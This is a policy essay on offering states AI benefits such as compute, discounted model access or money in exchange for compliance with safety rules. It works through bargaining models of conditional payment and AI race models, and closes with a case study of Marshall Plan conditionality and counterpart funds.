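# Sharing AI's benefits to win other states' compliance with safety rules

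## What is offered, what is asked and who could pay

AI benefit sharing means giving other states part of the gains from artificial intelligence, as money, computing power, access to models or technical help. Much of it resembles ordinary development aid, but it can also be offered in exchange for the recipients' compliance with safety rules.

In a hypothetical deal, the United States makes an offer to a middle-income country that has a growing data-centre industry but no AI developer close to the leaders. The country's ministries, universities and companies would get ten years of access to a leading American model at a fifth of the list price. In return, the country would pass a law requiring a licence to train very large models on its territory, and its customs service would stop traders from re-exporting advanced AI chips. The country would gain a technology it could not build and could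 otherwise afford only in small amounts. For the United States, the deal would remove one place where someone could train a dangerous model undetected and one route by which chips reach buyers it has barred.

This bargain is invented, though governments have struck real deals over chips since 2024, and proposals such as Chips for Peace would build a coalition on this kind of exchange. It is hard to know whether the offer would change anything. The country might have passed the law anyway, or it might take the cheap access and let the customs checks lapse. The United States might also lose interest in year three.

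The provider is the state or coalition that offers a benefit, and the recipient is the state that gets the offer. Conditionality means making the benefit depend on what the recipient does. Nonproliferation means preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, or of the materials and equipment needed to build them.

### What a provider can give

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the options by the stage of production at which sharing happens.

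A provider can share the resources used to develop AI: data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods, and above all compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. One example is a common pool of compute modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that many states fund together. Dennis and colleagues point out that one resource alone may be worth little, since chips are little help to a country without engineers who can use them.

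A provider can instead share access to finished systems. The user may get an application, an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers), or the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run a copy. Subsidies and export credit also count as sharing access. The sums so far have been tiny. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology. There is certainly room for a discount, since in early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per head in a low-income country.

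The last option is to share the financial proceeds. Companies could pledge profits above some threshold, or governments could pay into a global fund. In their shorter summary of the same report, Clare, Manning and Dennis also mention an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. Cash is the most flexible benefit because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most.

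For a provider that wants something in return, being able to stop the benefit after a breach matters at least as much as the stage of production. A provider can cut off an API or a cloud account within the day, but it cannot take back money already spent, training already given to engineers or weights already downloaded.

### Why a provider would give it

People call for benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want faster growth in poor countries and help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want technological self-determination, meaning that a country can build, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms without depending on a foreign supplier. The strategic motive, which Dennis and colleagues call geopolitical, is to serve the provider's interests. Sharing may persuade other states to adopt common safety standards, make losing an AI race seem less damaging, spread defensive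 tools such as better cybersecurity, or strengthen partnerships against a rival.

These motives conflict. A development agency would send most of the benefits to the poorest countries, while a government buying compliance would send most to the countries whose behaviour matters to it, many of which are not poor. The conflict with self-determination is deeper, because a revocable benefit gives the provider useful control by creating the dependence that the recipient's government fears. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could use shared AI for coercion, or withdraw it once the recipient relies on it, and add that a state with geopolitical aims may see this as an advantage. They also warn about terms that forbid the recipient to develop competing models or tie it to one company's cloud. Such terms might serve nonproliferation, but they might equally serve the company's interests.

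### Benefits, power and the timing of payment

Subsidised access to a model for hospitals and tax offices leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged. Giving the recipient the weights of the provider's best model, or a veto over when the provider may deploy its next one, shifts that balance and counts as power sharing. The line is blurry, because a recipient could use a large enough irrevocable payment to build a chip industry or an army.

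A provider can share AI's benefits without sharing its full AI capabilities. It can offer narrow models built for medicine or logistics, or general models a generation behind its best. It can also monitor use, limit speed, or supply compute that recipients may use to run existing models but not to train new ones. These limits make the offer less attractive, and a state that must give up something large will probably ask for more. If the provider is about to become much stronger, the recipient has little reason to rely on promises of future benefits unless it has some leverage over the provider.

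Sharing power is also risky. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, tempting the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

The parties must also settle who acts first. Under payment on promise, the provider hands over the benefit in return for a commitment to act later. Under payment on performance, it hands over the benefit only after it has seen the recipient take the required step or meet the required standard. In the imagined trade, the United States could start the discount when the country's president signs the agreement, or wait until the licensing office is open and an audit of chip shipments finds no violations. The order determines who carries the risk. A provider that delivers first may get nothing in return, while a recipient that performs first may rewrite its laws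 and then see a new administration in Washington drop the programme. Remote access reduces the problem because it is supplied month by month. Whatever the terms of the first month, the provider can make every later month depend on the recipient's conduct, which it cannot do after handing over a lump sum.

### What a provider can ask

Domestic safety regulation is the easiest demand for most states to meet. A country where nobody plans a very large training run gives up little by requiring a licence for one. The government has to hire some officials, and its companies lose a freedom they were not using. Because the rule changes so little, the provider should not offer much in return for it, at least today. The rule would start to matter if training became cheap, or if a developer sought out a country with lax regulation.

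Chip tracking and export controls cost more, because they take business away from people who already have it. A country that chips are smuggled through would lose the trade, pay for the customs work and annoy Beijing if it cooperated. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the gap as a sign of smuggling. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's compute, so a provider has good reason to offer something in return for cooperation.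 According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), American policymakers increasingly favour location verification, which helps regulators find out where a chip physically is.

States would also be asked to let foreign or international inspectors enter data centres and check what runs there. The direct expense is small, but inspection exposes companies' secrets, and military secrets too if the armed forces use the same data centres.

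Limits on training are a greater sacrifice still for a state whose developers would hit the ceiling, since it accepts that its own industry will stay behind. The greatest sacrifice is giving up a national programme in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A state that disbands such a programme loses the future income, the military uses and its fallback if the provider later cuts off access, because it cannot rebuild a team and a stock of chips in a few months. Both sides know this beforehand, and this commitment problem, as theorists call it, may be enough to make the deal fail even if both would gain from it.

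The ranking is based on a state that has something to lose at every step. A country with no frontier programme loses nothing by renouncing one, and a trading hub may well lose more from the ban on re-export than from anything else on the list.

### Who holds the assets

At the end of 2026, most of the AI compute that anyone could share is in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same research that it was 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Other countries have much less compute. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University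 of Oxford research that found data centres suitable for advanced AI development in only 32 countries.

The United States and China are much closer in model performance than in compute. Together they account for nearly all the training compute behind frontier models in the database charted in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. A 2026 Stanford study, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Models that anyone can download lag the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

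That weakens an American offer of model access, because a recipient that refuses can still get a free model that is only months older. An offer of compute is harder to match. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Governments own little of this compute. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google alone has around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. (These figures count chips by owner, wherever they are, while the 72 percent above counts them by location.) *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows that the share of the largest AI computing clusters held by governments and universities has shrunk. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies,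 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The "China" category in that dataset covers companies based there and does not imply state ownership.

In the imagined trade, the American government would be offering a model that belongs to one company and runs on chips that belong to another. The government itself can pay for the discount and grant or refuse export licences. It could also tax AI profits and share the revenue, though companies and their shareholders would resist. Any public budget would struggle to match the scale of the industry's spending. Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud and internet companies would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026, and the Export-Import Bank's $8 million is tiny by comparison. A ten-year promise of access also depends on the developer staying in business and continuing to sell that product for all ten years.

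### Who receives the offer

Most states are not trying to develop frontier AI and have no prospect of doing so. According to World Bank figures for June 2025, cited by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 in *从人工智能“时代之问”到29国签署协定* (2026), high-income countries have 77 percent of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres and low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent. Many of their governments are too indebted for costly AI industrial policy. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, from the Center for Global Development, advises them to concentrate on adopting the technology.

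Donated chips would not necessarily change these states' position. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, models the trade in compute across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because most of the cost is hardware, which sells at a world price. Modest worries about regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Such states would probably gain more from money, connectivity and cheap access than from a data centre, and a fairly small offer might win their compliance. They have little to give in return, however, unless chips pass through their ports.

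Middle powers have something the leaders need. One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in America's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print advanced chips. Other countries have smaller roles. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Vietnam hosts four of them, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese firms are linked to only one. Liu and Turobov caution that having a company's headquarters or a factory in a country doesn't prove that its government controls the activity.

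A few middle powers also host companies with frontier ambitions; in January 2025 Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. These governments can afford full-price subscriptions, so discounts are unlikely to sway them. They may care more about a reliable supply of chips, or about influence. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that countries other than the United States and China have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A provider could respond by giving these countries real decision rights, which would mean sharing power.

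The demand that matters for a rival great power is that it limit or end its own frontier programme, which is also the hardest demand to accept. Money and model access could hardly compensate China for this, because its models are already close to the best. Dennis and colleagues consider a case in which the American lead is so large that Washington shares some benefits with its competitors, on strict conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect greater political and security obstacles than with any other recipient. China also provides benefits to other states. 虎嗅网 reports that in July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Beijing promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

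## When an offer can change a state's choice

A state that could take a benefit without doing the work it promised will do that work only if it would lose more by cheating than it would save. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how large the benefit must be to deter cheating. The model treats each government as a single actor that compares the value of its options.

### The price of compliance

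Each year, the recipient gets a benefit worth b and pays a compliance cost c. In the imagined trade, c would be the cost of the licensing office and customs checks, plus the business that chip traders lose. If the deal ends, the recipient gets its outside option, worth o a year. A gain next year is worth d times the same gain today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1. A recipient that always complies earns b − c every year, a stream worth (b − c)/(1 − d) today.

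A recipient that cheats keeps the benefit and saves c. Each year the provider detects the breach with probability p and, having detected it, withholds the benefit for good with probability q. So in any year the cheat loses the benefit with probability pq and gets o from then on. Otherwise it carries on, with the same odds the next year. If V is the value of cheating, then

V = b + d[(1 − pq)V + pq·o/(1 − d)].

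Compliance holds if (b − c)/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Solving for V and multiplying out turns this into

d·pq·b ≥ d·pq·o + c(1 − d + d·pq),

and dividing by d·pq gives

b ≥ o + c[1 + (1 − d)/(d·p·q)].

The benefit has to match the state's outside option (o), cover its compliance cost (c) and include a premium of c(1 − d)/(d·p·q). The premium is needed because cheating saves the state money immediately, while the punishment comes later or never. If the provider offers only o + c, the state will sign the agreement and then break it.

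Take c = 10, d = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The lowest annual benefit that sustains compliance is then:

| Chance that the provider withholds after detecting a breach (q) | No outside offer (o = 0) | Rival offer worth 8 (o = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.1 | 32.2 | 40.2 |

If the provider always withholds benefits after a breach, a state that cheats can expect two years of benefits before losing them. If the provider withholds them only one time in ten, the state can expect twenty years, and the smallest offer that would win its compliance rises from 12.2 to 32.2. A rival offer of 8 raises that minimum by 8 in either case. A free model a few months behind the best ones works like a rival offer because the recipient keeps it after a breach.

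Detection and withholding enter the formula only as a product, so better inspection cannot make up for a provider that is reluctant to withhold benefits. With q at 0.1, even perfect detection lowers the minimum offer only to 21.1. Development lenders have often kept paying governments that broke their conditions, which suggests that a low q is a realistic worry. Impatience also raises the minimum offer. If the recipient's leaders expect to lose office soon and d is only 0.5, it is 30 even with q at 1.

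### Why a payment in advance buys nothing

If the provider pays a single sum B at the signing and cannot get it back, a recipient that complies forever ends up with B − c/(1 − d), while one that cheats ends up with B. Cheating leaves the recipient better off by c/(1 − d), or 100 with the numbers above, however large B is, because the recipient keeps B either way.

This assumes that losing the benefit is the only penalty. A recipient may also fear sanctions or want a good reputation with future donors, in which case those motives, rather than the benefit, sustain its compliance. An irrevocable gift can still help by lowering c. For example, scanners and trained customs staff might make checks on chip shipments so easy that a state would gain little by evading them.

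Paying a state only after it complies solves the problem for a single act, such as dismantling a computing cluster in front of inspectors. It works less well for an ongoing duty, because a payment for last year's customs checks gives the state no reason to carry out this year's.

### When the provider has reason to stop paying

So far the provider has kept its side of the bargain. Suppose that the recipient's restraint is worth v a year to the provider, and that the recipient would need k years to rebuild what it gave up. If the provider stops paying, it enjoys k years of restraint for nothing and then loses it for good. Honouring the deal is worth (v − b)/(1 − d), and breaking it is worth v(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). The provider therefore has reason to keep paying only if

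b ≤ v·d^k.

If the payment is 12.2 and the recipient could rebuild in one year, v must be at least 13.6. If rebuilding would take ten years, v must be about 35. This is the simplest form of the commitment problem, in which a recipient that disarms more thoroughly has less reason to believe the promise of payment.

If the provider gained a decisive lead in AI, the recipient would lose leverage in two ways. As the gap widens, k grows until rebuilding is hopeless, and d^k goes to zero. The provider may also become strong enough to defend itself against anything the recipient could build, which would lower v. The recipient would therefore want its money before then, but paying in advance would alarm the provider because it removes the recipient's reason to comply.

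One remedy is to divide the deal into small steps that each side can reverse. The recipient shuts one cluster, the provider delivers one batch of chips, and neither side risks much on the other's next move. In the example, though, moving from yearly to monthly payments lowers the price only from 12.2 to about 11.6 a year, because the chance of detecting a breach within any one month is also smaller. Inspection therefore has to speed up along with payment. Some concessions can't be split into reversible steps. A research team that has scattered to other employers will not reassemble because a payment is late. And if both sides know which step is last, neither has any later exchange to lose by breaking the deal at that step.

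The provider could instead place several years of payments in escrow, with a custodian who releases them as the recipient complies. That protects the recipient if the provider's government changes its mind. It may also raise q, since a custodian has fewer diplomatic reasons than a foreign ministry to overlook a breach. However, the custodian needs evidence that both sides accept, and must be someone neither side can control.

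Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers escrow for developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. A developer would deposit capital before deployment and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. To fully correct the developer's incentives, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. A smaller deposit would still deter uncertified deployment somewhat, though a leader that expected total dominance might reasonably forfeit it.

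Third-party custody applies the same idea to physical or digital assets. A neutral state could host the chips, or an international body could hold a copy of the model weights and release them if the provider stopped serving the recipient. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so the provider would have to keep depositing newer ones, which it could also stop doing.

### Paying a state not to arm

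*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of *Bargaining over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2019), explains how some deals of this kind can last without a custodian. In the model, a declining state bargains repeatedly, with no fixed end, with a rising state that could build nuclear weapons. Building them costs money and shifts power. The rising state does not build if it believes that its opponent would attack first, or if building costs too much. Otherwise, the declining state offers concessions at once, in proportion to what the programme is worth, and the rising state accepts them.

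Suppose the two states divide 100 a year. The rising state would get 30 unarmed and 50 armed, but building and keeping the weapons would cost it the equivalent of 8 a year. Arming would leave it with 42, so a standing offer of 42 is just enough to stop it. The other state keeps 58, instead of the 50 it would get against an armed opponent. The promise to pay is credible because the rising state can still arm. If the other state later cut the offer back to 30, the rising state would build the weapons, and the 8 a year would be wasted.

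This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a frontier AI programme closed so that it can't be restarted. The provider would see a recipient that kept some engineers and chips in reserve as only half-committed, but that reserve would be the recipient's main assurance of getting the promised benefits.

In a guest post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, Spaniel adds that a large enough offer works even if the declining state cannot see whether its opponent is building. In the inequality above, compliance collapses when p is zero. The results seem to differ because refraining from building weapons saves a state money, while policing its chip traders requires spending. So a state that gives up an expensive frontier programme might need less monitoring than a trading hub that promises customs checks. However, it would need an offer close to what the programme would have brought. If the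 programme had a real chance of bringing dominance, that could be more than any provider would offer.

Spaniel also sees an unusual role for inspections, which is to make building a bomb more expensive. Inspectors close off the likeliest places to build one, which are also the cheapest, so a secret programme costs more and a bribe to prevent it can be smaller. Up to a point, the rising state gains from this, because if building is very cheap, the necessary bribe is so large that the declining state would rather fight. In a reply on the same page, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro emphasise information instead. They argue that good inspections prevent arming because a state that expects to be detected also expects to be attacked. The disagreement matters for AI because, if the value of inspection comes mainly from the threat of force, a provider that has ruled out force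 will gain less from inspecting data centres than the nuclear literature might suggest.

Even a well-designed offer can fail if the provider is unsure what the recipient could build. According to the summary of Spaniel's talk in Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the best offer in that situation can leave some chance that the other state arms anyway. An offer generous enough for the most capable recipient would give less capable ones more than they need to comply, so the provider may reasonably prefer to take the risk.

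### Adversaries, and states that want to be bought off

In *The trouble with carrots*, Drezner (1999) examines economic inducements and names two obstacles in the subtitle, transaction costs and conflict expectations. Transaction costs are what it takes to negotiate, check and enforce an exchange when no court has authority over the parties. Conflict expectations are beliefs about future disputes. A provider that expects to confront the recipient again has to consider whether the benefit will strengthen an opponent and whether granting it will invite more demands. It has few such worries when the recipient is an ally.

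*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models sanctions as a game in which both the state imposing them and its target weigh future conflict as well as immediate cost. A state is more willing to sanction an adversary than a friend, but an adversary concedes less because a concession now would weaken it in the next dispute. Although the model is about sanctions, the same fear would make an adversary wary of a benefit that came with conditions. In the inequality, expected conflict raises the recipient's c and lowers the most the provider will offer. A deal is therefore easiest to reach between friends, but the provider probably worries least about friends' AI programmes.

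Offering states benefits for restraint also rewards them for having a programme to restrain. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a commentary on Spaniel's model, notes that a state which threatens to arm and then accepts a payoff ends up better off than if nobody had expected it to arm. In the numerical example, the ability to build alone is worth 12 a year. Other governments can learn from this, and some may already have learned it from North Korea and Iran, whose nuclear programmes brought offers that states without one never received. A middle power with no AI laboratory near the frontier might announce one partly to get an offer for giving it up.

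Paying states to give up risky AI activities could encourage others to threaten such activities in order to be paid. This is less of a danger with frontier programmes, because a state that plainly could not afford one would get nothing for renouncing it. The danger is greater with cheaper activities, such as hosting lightly regulated data centres, which more states could credibly threaten. A provider could pay every state that meets a standard, including those that never started a programme. That would remove most of the reward for starting one, but the provider would also be paying many governments for what they would have done anyway.

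### What sharing the prize does in models of AI races

A large lead in AI makes a state's promises to share the benefits hard to believe, and the hope of gaining such a lead is also a reason to race. In several recent models, researchers examine whether states or companies would race less if the loser could count on a share of the benefits.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where winning brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent, at a cost of C to both states, while a winner that paused causes none. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

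C ≥ [W/(1 − s)]·(1 − e^(−B))·P − 1.

Here s, the chance that a racing winner stays safe, is 0.85. P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is the advantage from racing, which equals (1 − s) divided by the level of technological uncertainty.

For two evenly matched states and an uncertainty of 0.1, the formula puts the threshold for C at about 1.6 when W = 1 and at 0.8 when W = 0.7. A joint pause can therefore hold under a milder catastrophe (C) when the winner's advantage (W) is smaller. Under a second formula, a state whose rival is racing will pause only if C exceeds 8.9 when W = 1, or 5.9 when W = 0.7. Between the lower and upper thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Sharing the prize widens the range of C over which a joint pause is possible but does not ensure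 one. W also covers hostility and how quickly a lead becomes military power, so a treaty that shared only revenue would change only part of W.

Tan reaches a more pessimistic view of danger and a more hopeful one of sharing. Two identical players can each deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. A catastrophe costs both players D. The leader's payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. A player prefers to lead once the first exceeds the second. The catastrophe term is the same in both and cancels, much as the advance payment did, which leaves a pre-emption threshold of

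V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Above this value, each player would rather deploy than let the other deploy, however terrible D is. The threshold rises with the follower's share, S. Raising S from 0 to 0.25 halves 1 − 2S and so doubles the threshold, which grows without limit as S approaches one half. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses the same formula, with S between 0 and one half.

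Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range between the pre-emption threshold and the higher value at which deployment would be worth its risks to the leader. In this range, players deploy at an expected loss. The region closes when S reaches (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D). With I = 1 and π = 0.5, the follower needs a quarter of the prize if D = 1 and about 45 percent if D = 10. If D is catastrophic, the leader would have to give away almost half, which is far more than cheap access to a model and would clearly count as power sharing.

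These results assume two symmetric players, a single decision to deploy and a follower who is certain to receive the share. Kapelko objects to the last assumption because a clause that redistributes the winnings needs an enforcer, and no world government exists. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary intermediary that arranges for laboratories to share compute and data, charges them a fee and spends it on safety research. Sharing resources, in this scheme or any other, makes each participant's AI more valuable and so brings deployment closer, and the fee has to offset that effect. If too much of the funded research also advances capabilities, enlarging the scheme does not solve the problem.

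Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that danger can deter racing. They model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At middling risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is worthwhile in their game because a firm that slows down can lower the risk, whereas in Tan's game a player that waits faces the same catastrophe from its rival. They also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Their firms have no prize to share, so the result helps show when sharing would be needed, but not how much.

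Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories competing for a prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. Cutting that share to a quarter lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 48.7 percent, because the laboratories put much less of their compute into advancing capabilities. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario, and the players are companies rather than states, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

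A deal between states also has to hold when either could secretly advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind that both pause while their stocks of compute keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years of pause it would need fewer than six. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, deterring a breach takes more monitoring. The agreement holds only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the worked example, it holds through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out agreement from the start. These dates are illustrative, because the payoffs are assumed and Gan says that no evidence guides the values put on survival and strategic control.

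In the same model, a follower with as much compute as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A provider that gave a rival chips in return for a pause could therefore shorten the pause, unless it could keep the rival from training new models on them.

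## The Marshall Plan and the embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1948–1954

In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered to help pay for Europe's recovery if the Europeans first agreed on a plan for it. Much of the continent was short of food, fuel and dollars, and the Communist parties of France and Italy looked strong enough to take power. Over the next seven years, American governments used the aid to press for economic reform, a Dutch settlement with Indonesia and an embargo on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. They got much of what they wanted each time, but it is harder to tell how much of that was because of the aid.

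### What Europe received and what it promised

Between April 1948 and June 1952 the United States gave sixteen countries about $13.3 billion ($143 billion in 2017 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*. Britain received $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion, Italy $1.5 billion, West Germany $1.4 billion and the Netherlands $1.1 billion. More than 90 percent of the aid was grants. The aid was small relative to the recipients' economies, with the average usually estimated at below 3 percent of national product a year. Critics of the programme say it never exceeded 5 percent.

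The United States had already sent Europe about $11 billion between mid-1945 and the end of 1947, mostly as loans and emergency relief, with little lasting effect. Unlike that aid, the new programme required the recipients to produce a joint plan. Sixteen governments met in Paris in July 1947 to write one. American officials feared that the draft would be little more than a list of requests, so the State Department said it would accept the plan only if the governments committed to production programmes, immediate steps towards stable money, lower trade barriers and a permanent organisation to coordinate the work. In their final report, in September, the governments made these commitments and asked for $19 billion.

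Each recipient then signed a bilateral agreement with the United States, on fairly uniform terms. It promised to stabilise its currency, balance its budget as soon as practicable, raise production and give American officials the economic information they needed to judge its progress. Most of these promises concerned the direction of policy, and a government could make them without knowing exactly what it would have to do.

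Congress kept some control by authorising the money a year at a time. Recipients got the first instalment in return for promises, but Congress could withhold later ones. The funds shrank from $6.2 billion in the first fifteen months to $4.1 billion the next year and $2.3 billion the year after. Recipients had known from the start that the aid would decline, so the threat of withdrawing it weakened as the programme went on.

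The recipients also had to propose, through the new Organization for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), how to divide the aid among themselves. They bickered a good deal, but the process made each government defend its economic programme to others that wanted the same dollars. The Congressional Research Service credits this peer pressure with helping to keep governments to their promises.

### Counterpart funds

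The local money that the grants generated gave American officials a second means of influence. Suppose that an Italian mill wanted $1 million of American cotton. The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the agency that ran the programme for the United States, covered the dollar cost. The mill paid for the cotton in lire, and the Italian government deposited lire worth $1 million in a special account called a counterpart fund. Up to 5 percent of the fund could go towards the ECA's expenses in Europe and raw materials that the United States needed. Italy owned the rest but could spend it only on projects that the ECA had approved.

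The United States could therefore object twice to the same dollar of aid, first when it shipped the cotton and again when Italy wanted to spend the lire. The second objection usually gave it less leverage, because a government with a central bank can create its own currency if it has to, but not dollars. Blocking the account hurt most when a government was trying to bring down inflation, because borrowing the same amount from the central bank would have undone that effort.

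By the end of 1951 these accounts had received about $8.6 billion, and the ECA had approved the use of roughly $7.6 billion. Some $4.8 billion went into investment, above all in power, transport and communications, and $2 billion went to pay off public debt.

France accounted for half of all the counterpart money spent on production. It already had a modernisation plan, drawn up under Jean Monnet before Marshall's speech, and the ECA was happy for the money to go into power stations and steel. But the two sides disagreed about inflation. In the autumn of 1948 the ECA's mission in Paris held back releases while the new government of Henri Queuille prepared tax increases and tighter limits on its borrowing from the Bank of France. Queuille acted and the ECA resumed releases, so refusing consent had some effect here. But the ECA could not easily do this often. Esposito, in *America's Feeble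 Weapon* (1994), a study of counterpart funds in France and Italy, stresses that American officials could not push a shaky centrist coalition very far without risking its collapse, which would have helped the Communists.

In Italy the cabinet had brought inflation down in 1947 and was building up its foreign reserves, but the ECA wanted it to spend more to increase investment and employment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ECA threatened Italy with the loss of aid for failing to adopt the programmes it recommended. Italian policy shifted at the end of 1949 and during 1950, a change that the economist Fabrizio Barca, cited in *Italian Economic Reconstruction and the Marshall Plan* (2009), calls a "correction of conduct". The timing suggests the ECA's criticism had some influence. But the government also faced high unemployment and land occupations in the south, and might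 well have changed its policy without American prompting.

Britain returned its counterpart funds to the Treasury to pay down debt, arguing that spending them would be inflationary. That left the ECA with no projects to approve, so it had little influence over how the British government ran the economy.

The ECA used aid most harshly in Greece, where it withheld funds in April 1950 to force a change in domestic policy. Sophoklis Venizelos's minority government fell that month, and Nikolaos Plastiras formed a coalition that American officials thought would be more stable. Greece depended on American money and weapons more than France and Britain did, and its government could hardly have won the civil war that had just ended without them.

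American control over the local money also weakened quickly once the programme ended. France mixed its later counterpart funds with other revenue, spent them as it wished, and then assigned suitable amounts to particular projects to satisfy the Americans.

### What the money did and what the conditions did

Western Europe's industrial production was 55 percent above its 1947 level by the end of 1951, and average national product rose by about a third over the four years of the programme. The aid was too small to account for much of this directly. If a country received aid worth 3 percent of its national income each year, put all of it into new equipment and earned a generous 15 percent return, this would add less than half a percentage point to its annual growth, compared with actual growth of about 7 percent a year.

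Alan Milward made the best-known sceptical case in 1984. As Crafts (2011) summarises it, the direct effect of the aid on growth was small, and the United States was not really able to rebuild Europe according to its own blueprint. Milward saw the crisis of 1947 as a shortage of dollars caused by ambitious investment in economies that were already growing. He argued that without the aid, most governments would have had to import less food and fewer consumer goods, but could have kept buying machinery.

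The money may still have helped. Eichengreen and Uzan, in *The Marshall Plan*, compared countries that received different amounts and found that large recipients recovered significantly faster than other industrial countries. Extra investment, imports and repaired infrastructure explained only a small part of the difference. They suggest that the aid mainly helped to create political stability, by making it easier for workers and employers to settle their disputes over wages and profits. That is plausible, but it is an explanation for the part of the difference that the measurable effects didn't account for, and a comparison of so few countries can't rule out other explanations.

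Relieving particular shortages may also have mattered more than the total amount of aid suggests. *The Marshall Plan, 1948–1951*, a survey of the economic research, cites work by Borchardt and Buchheim finding that raw material imports sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing. A cotton mill can't operate without cotton, even if cotton is a small share of national income. The survey adds that most such effects were probably temporary.

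The best recent evidence on the effect of the aid money comes from Italy. In *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2023) compared provinces that received more reconstruction grants with those that received less. Provinces that could modernise more of their infrastructure saw larger gains in farm output, especially of perishable crops, which spoil without good roads. They also gained more industrial firms and more labour-saving machinery. All the provinces had the same national government and were subject to the same American conditions, so the conditions can't explain the difference. This comparison can't show how much the whole country gained, because some firms that opened in a province that received more aid might otherwise have opened elsewhere in Italy.

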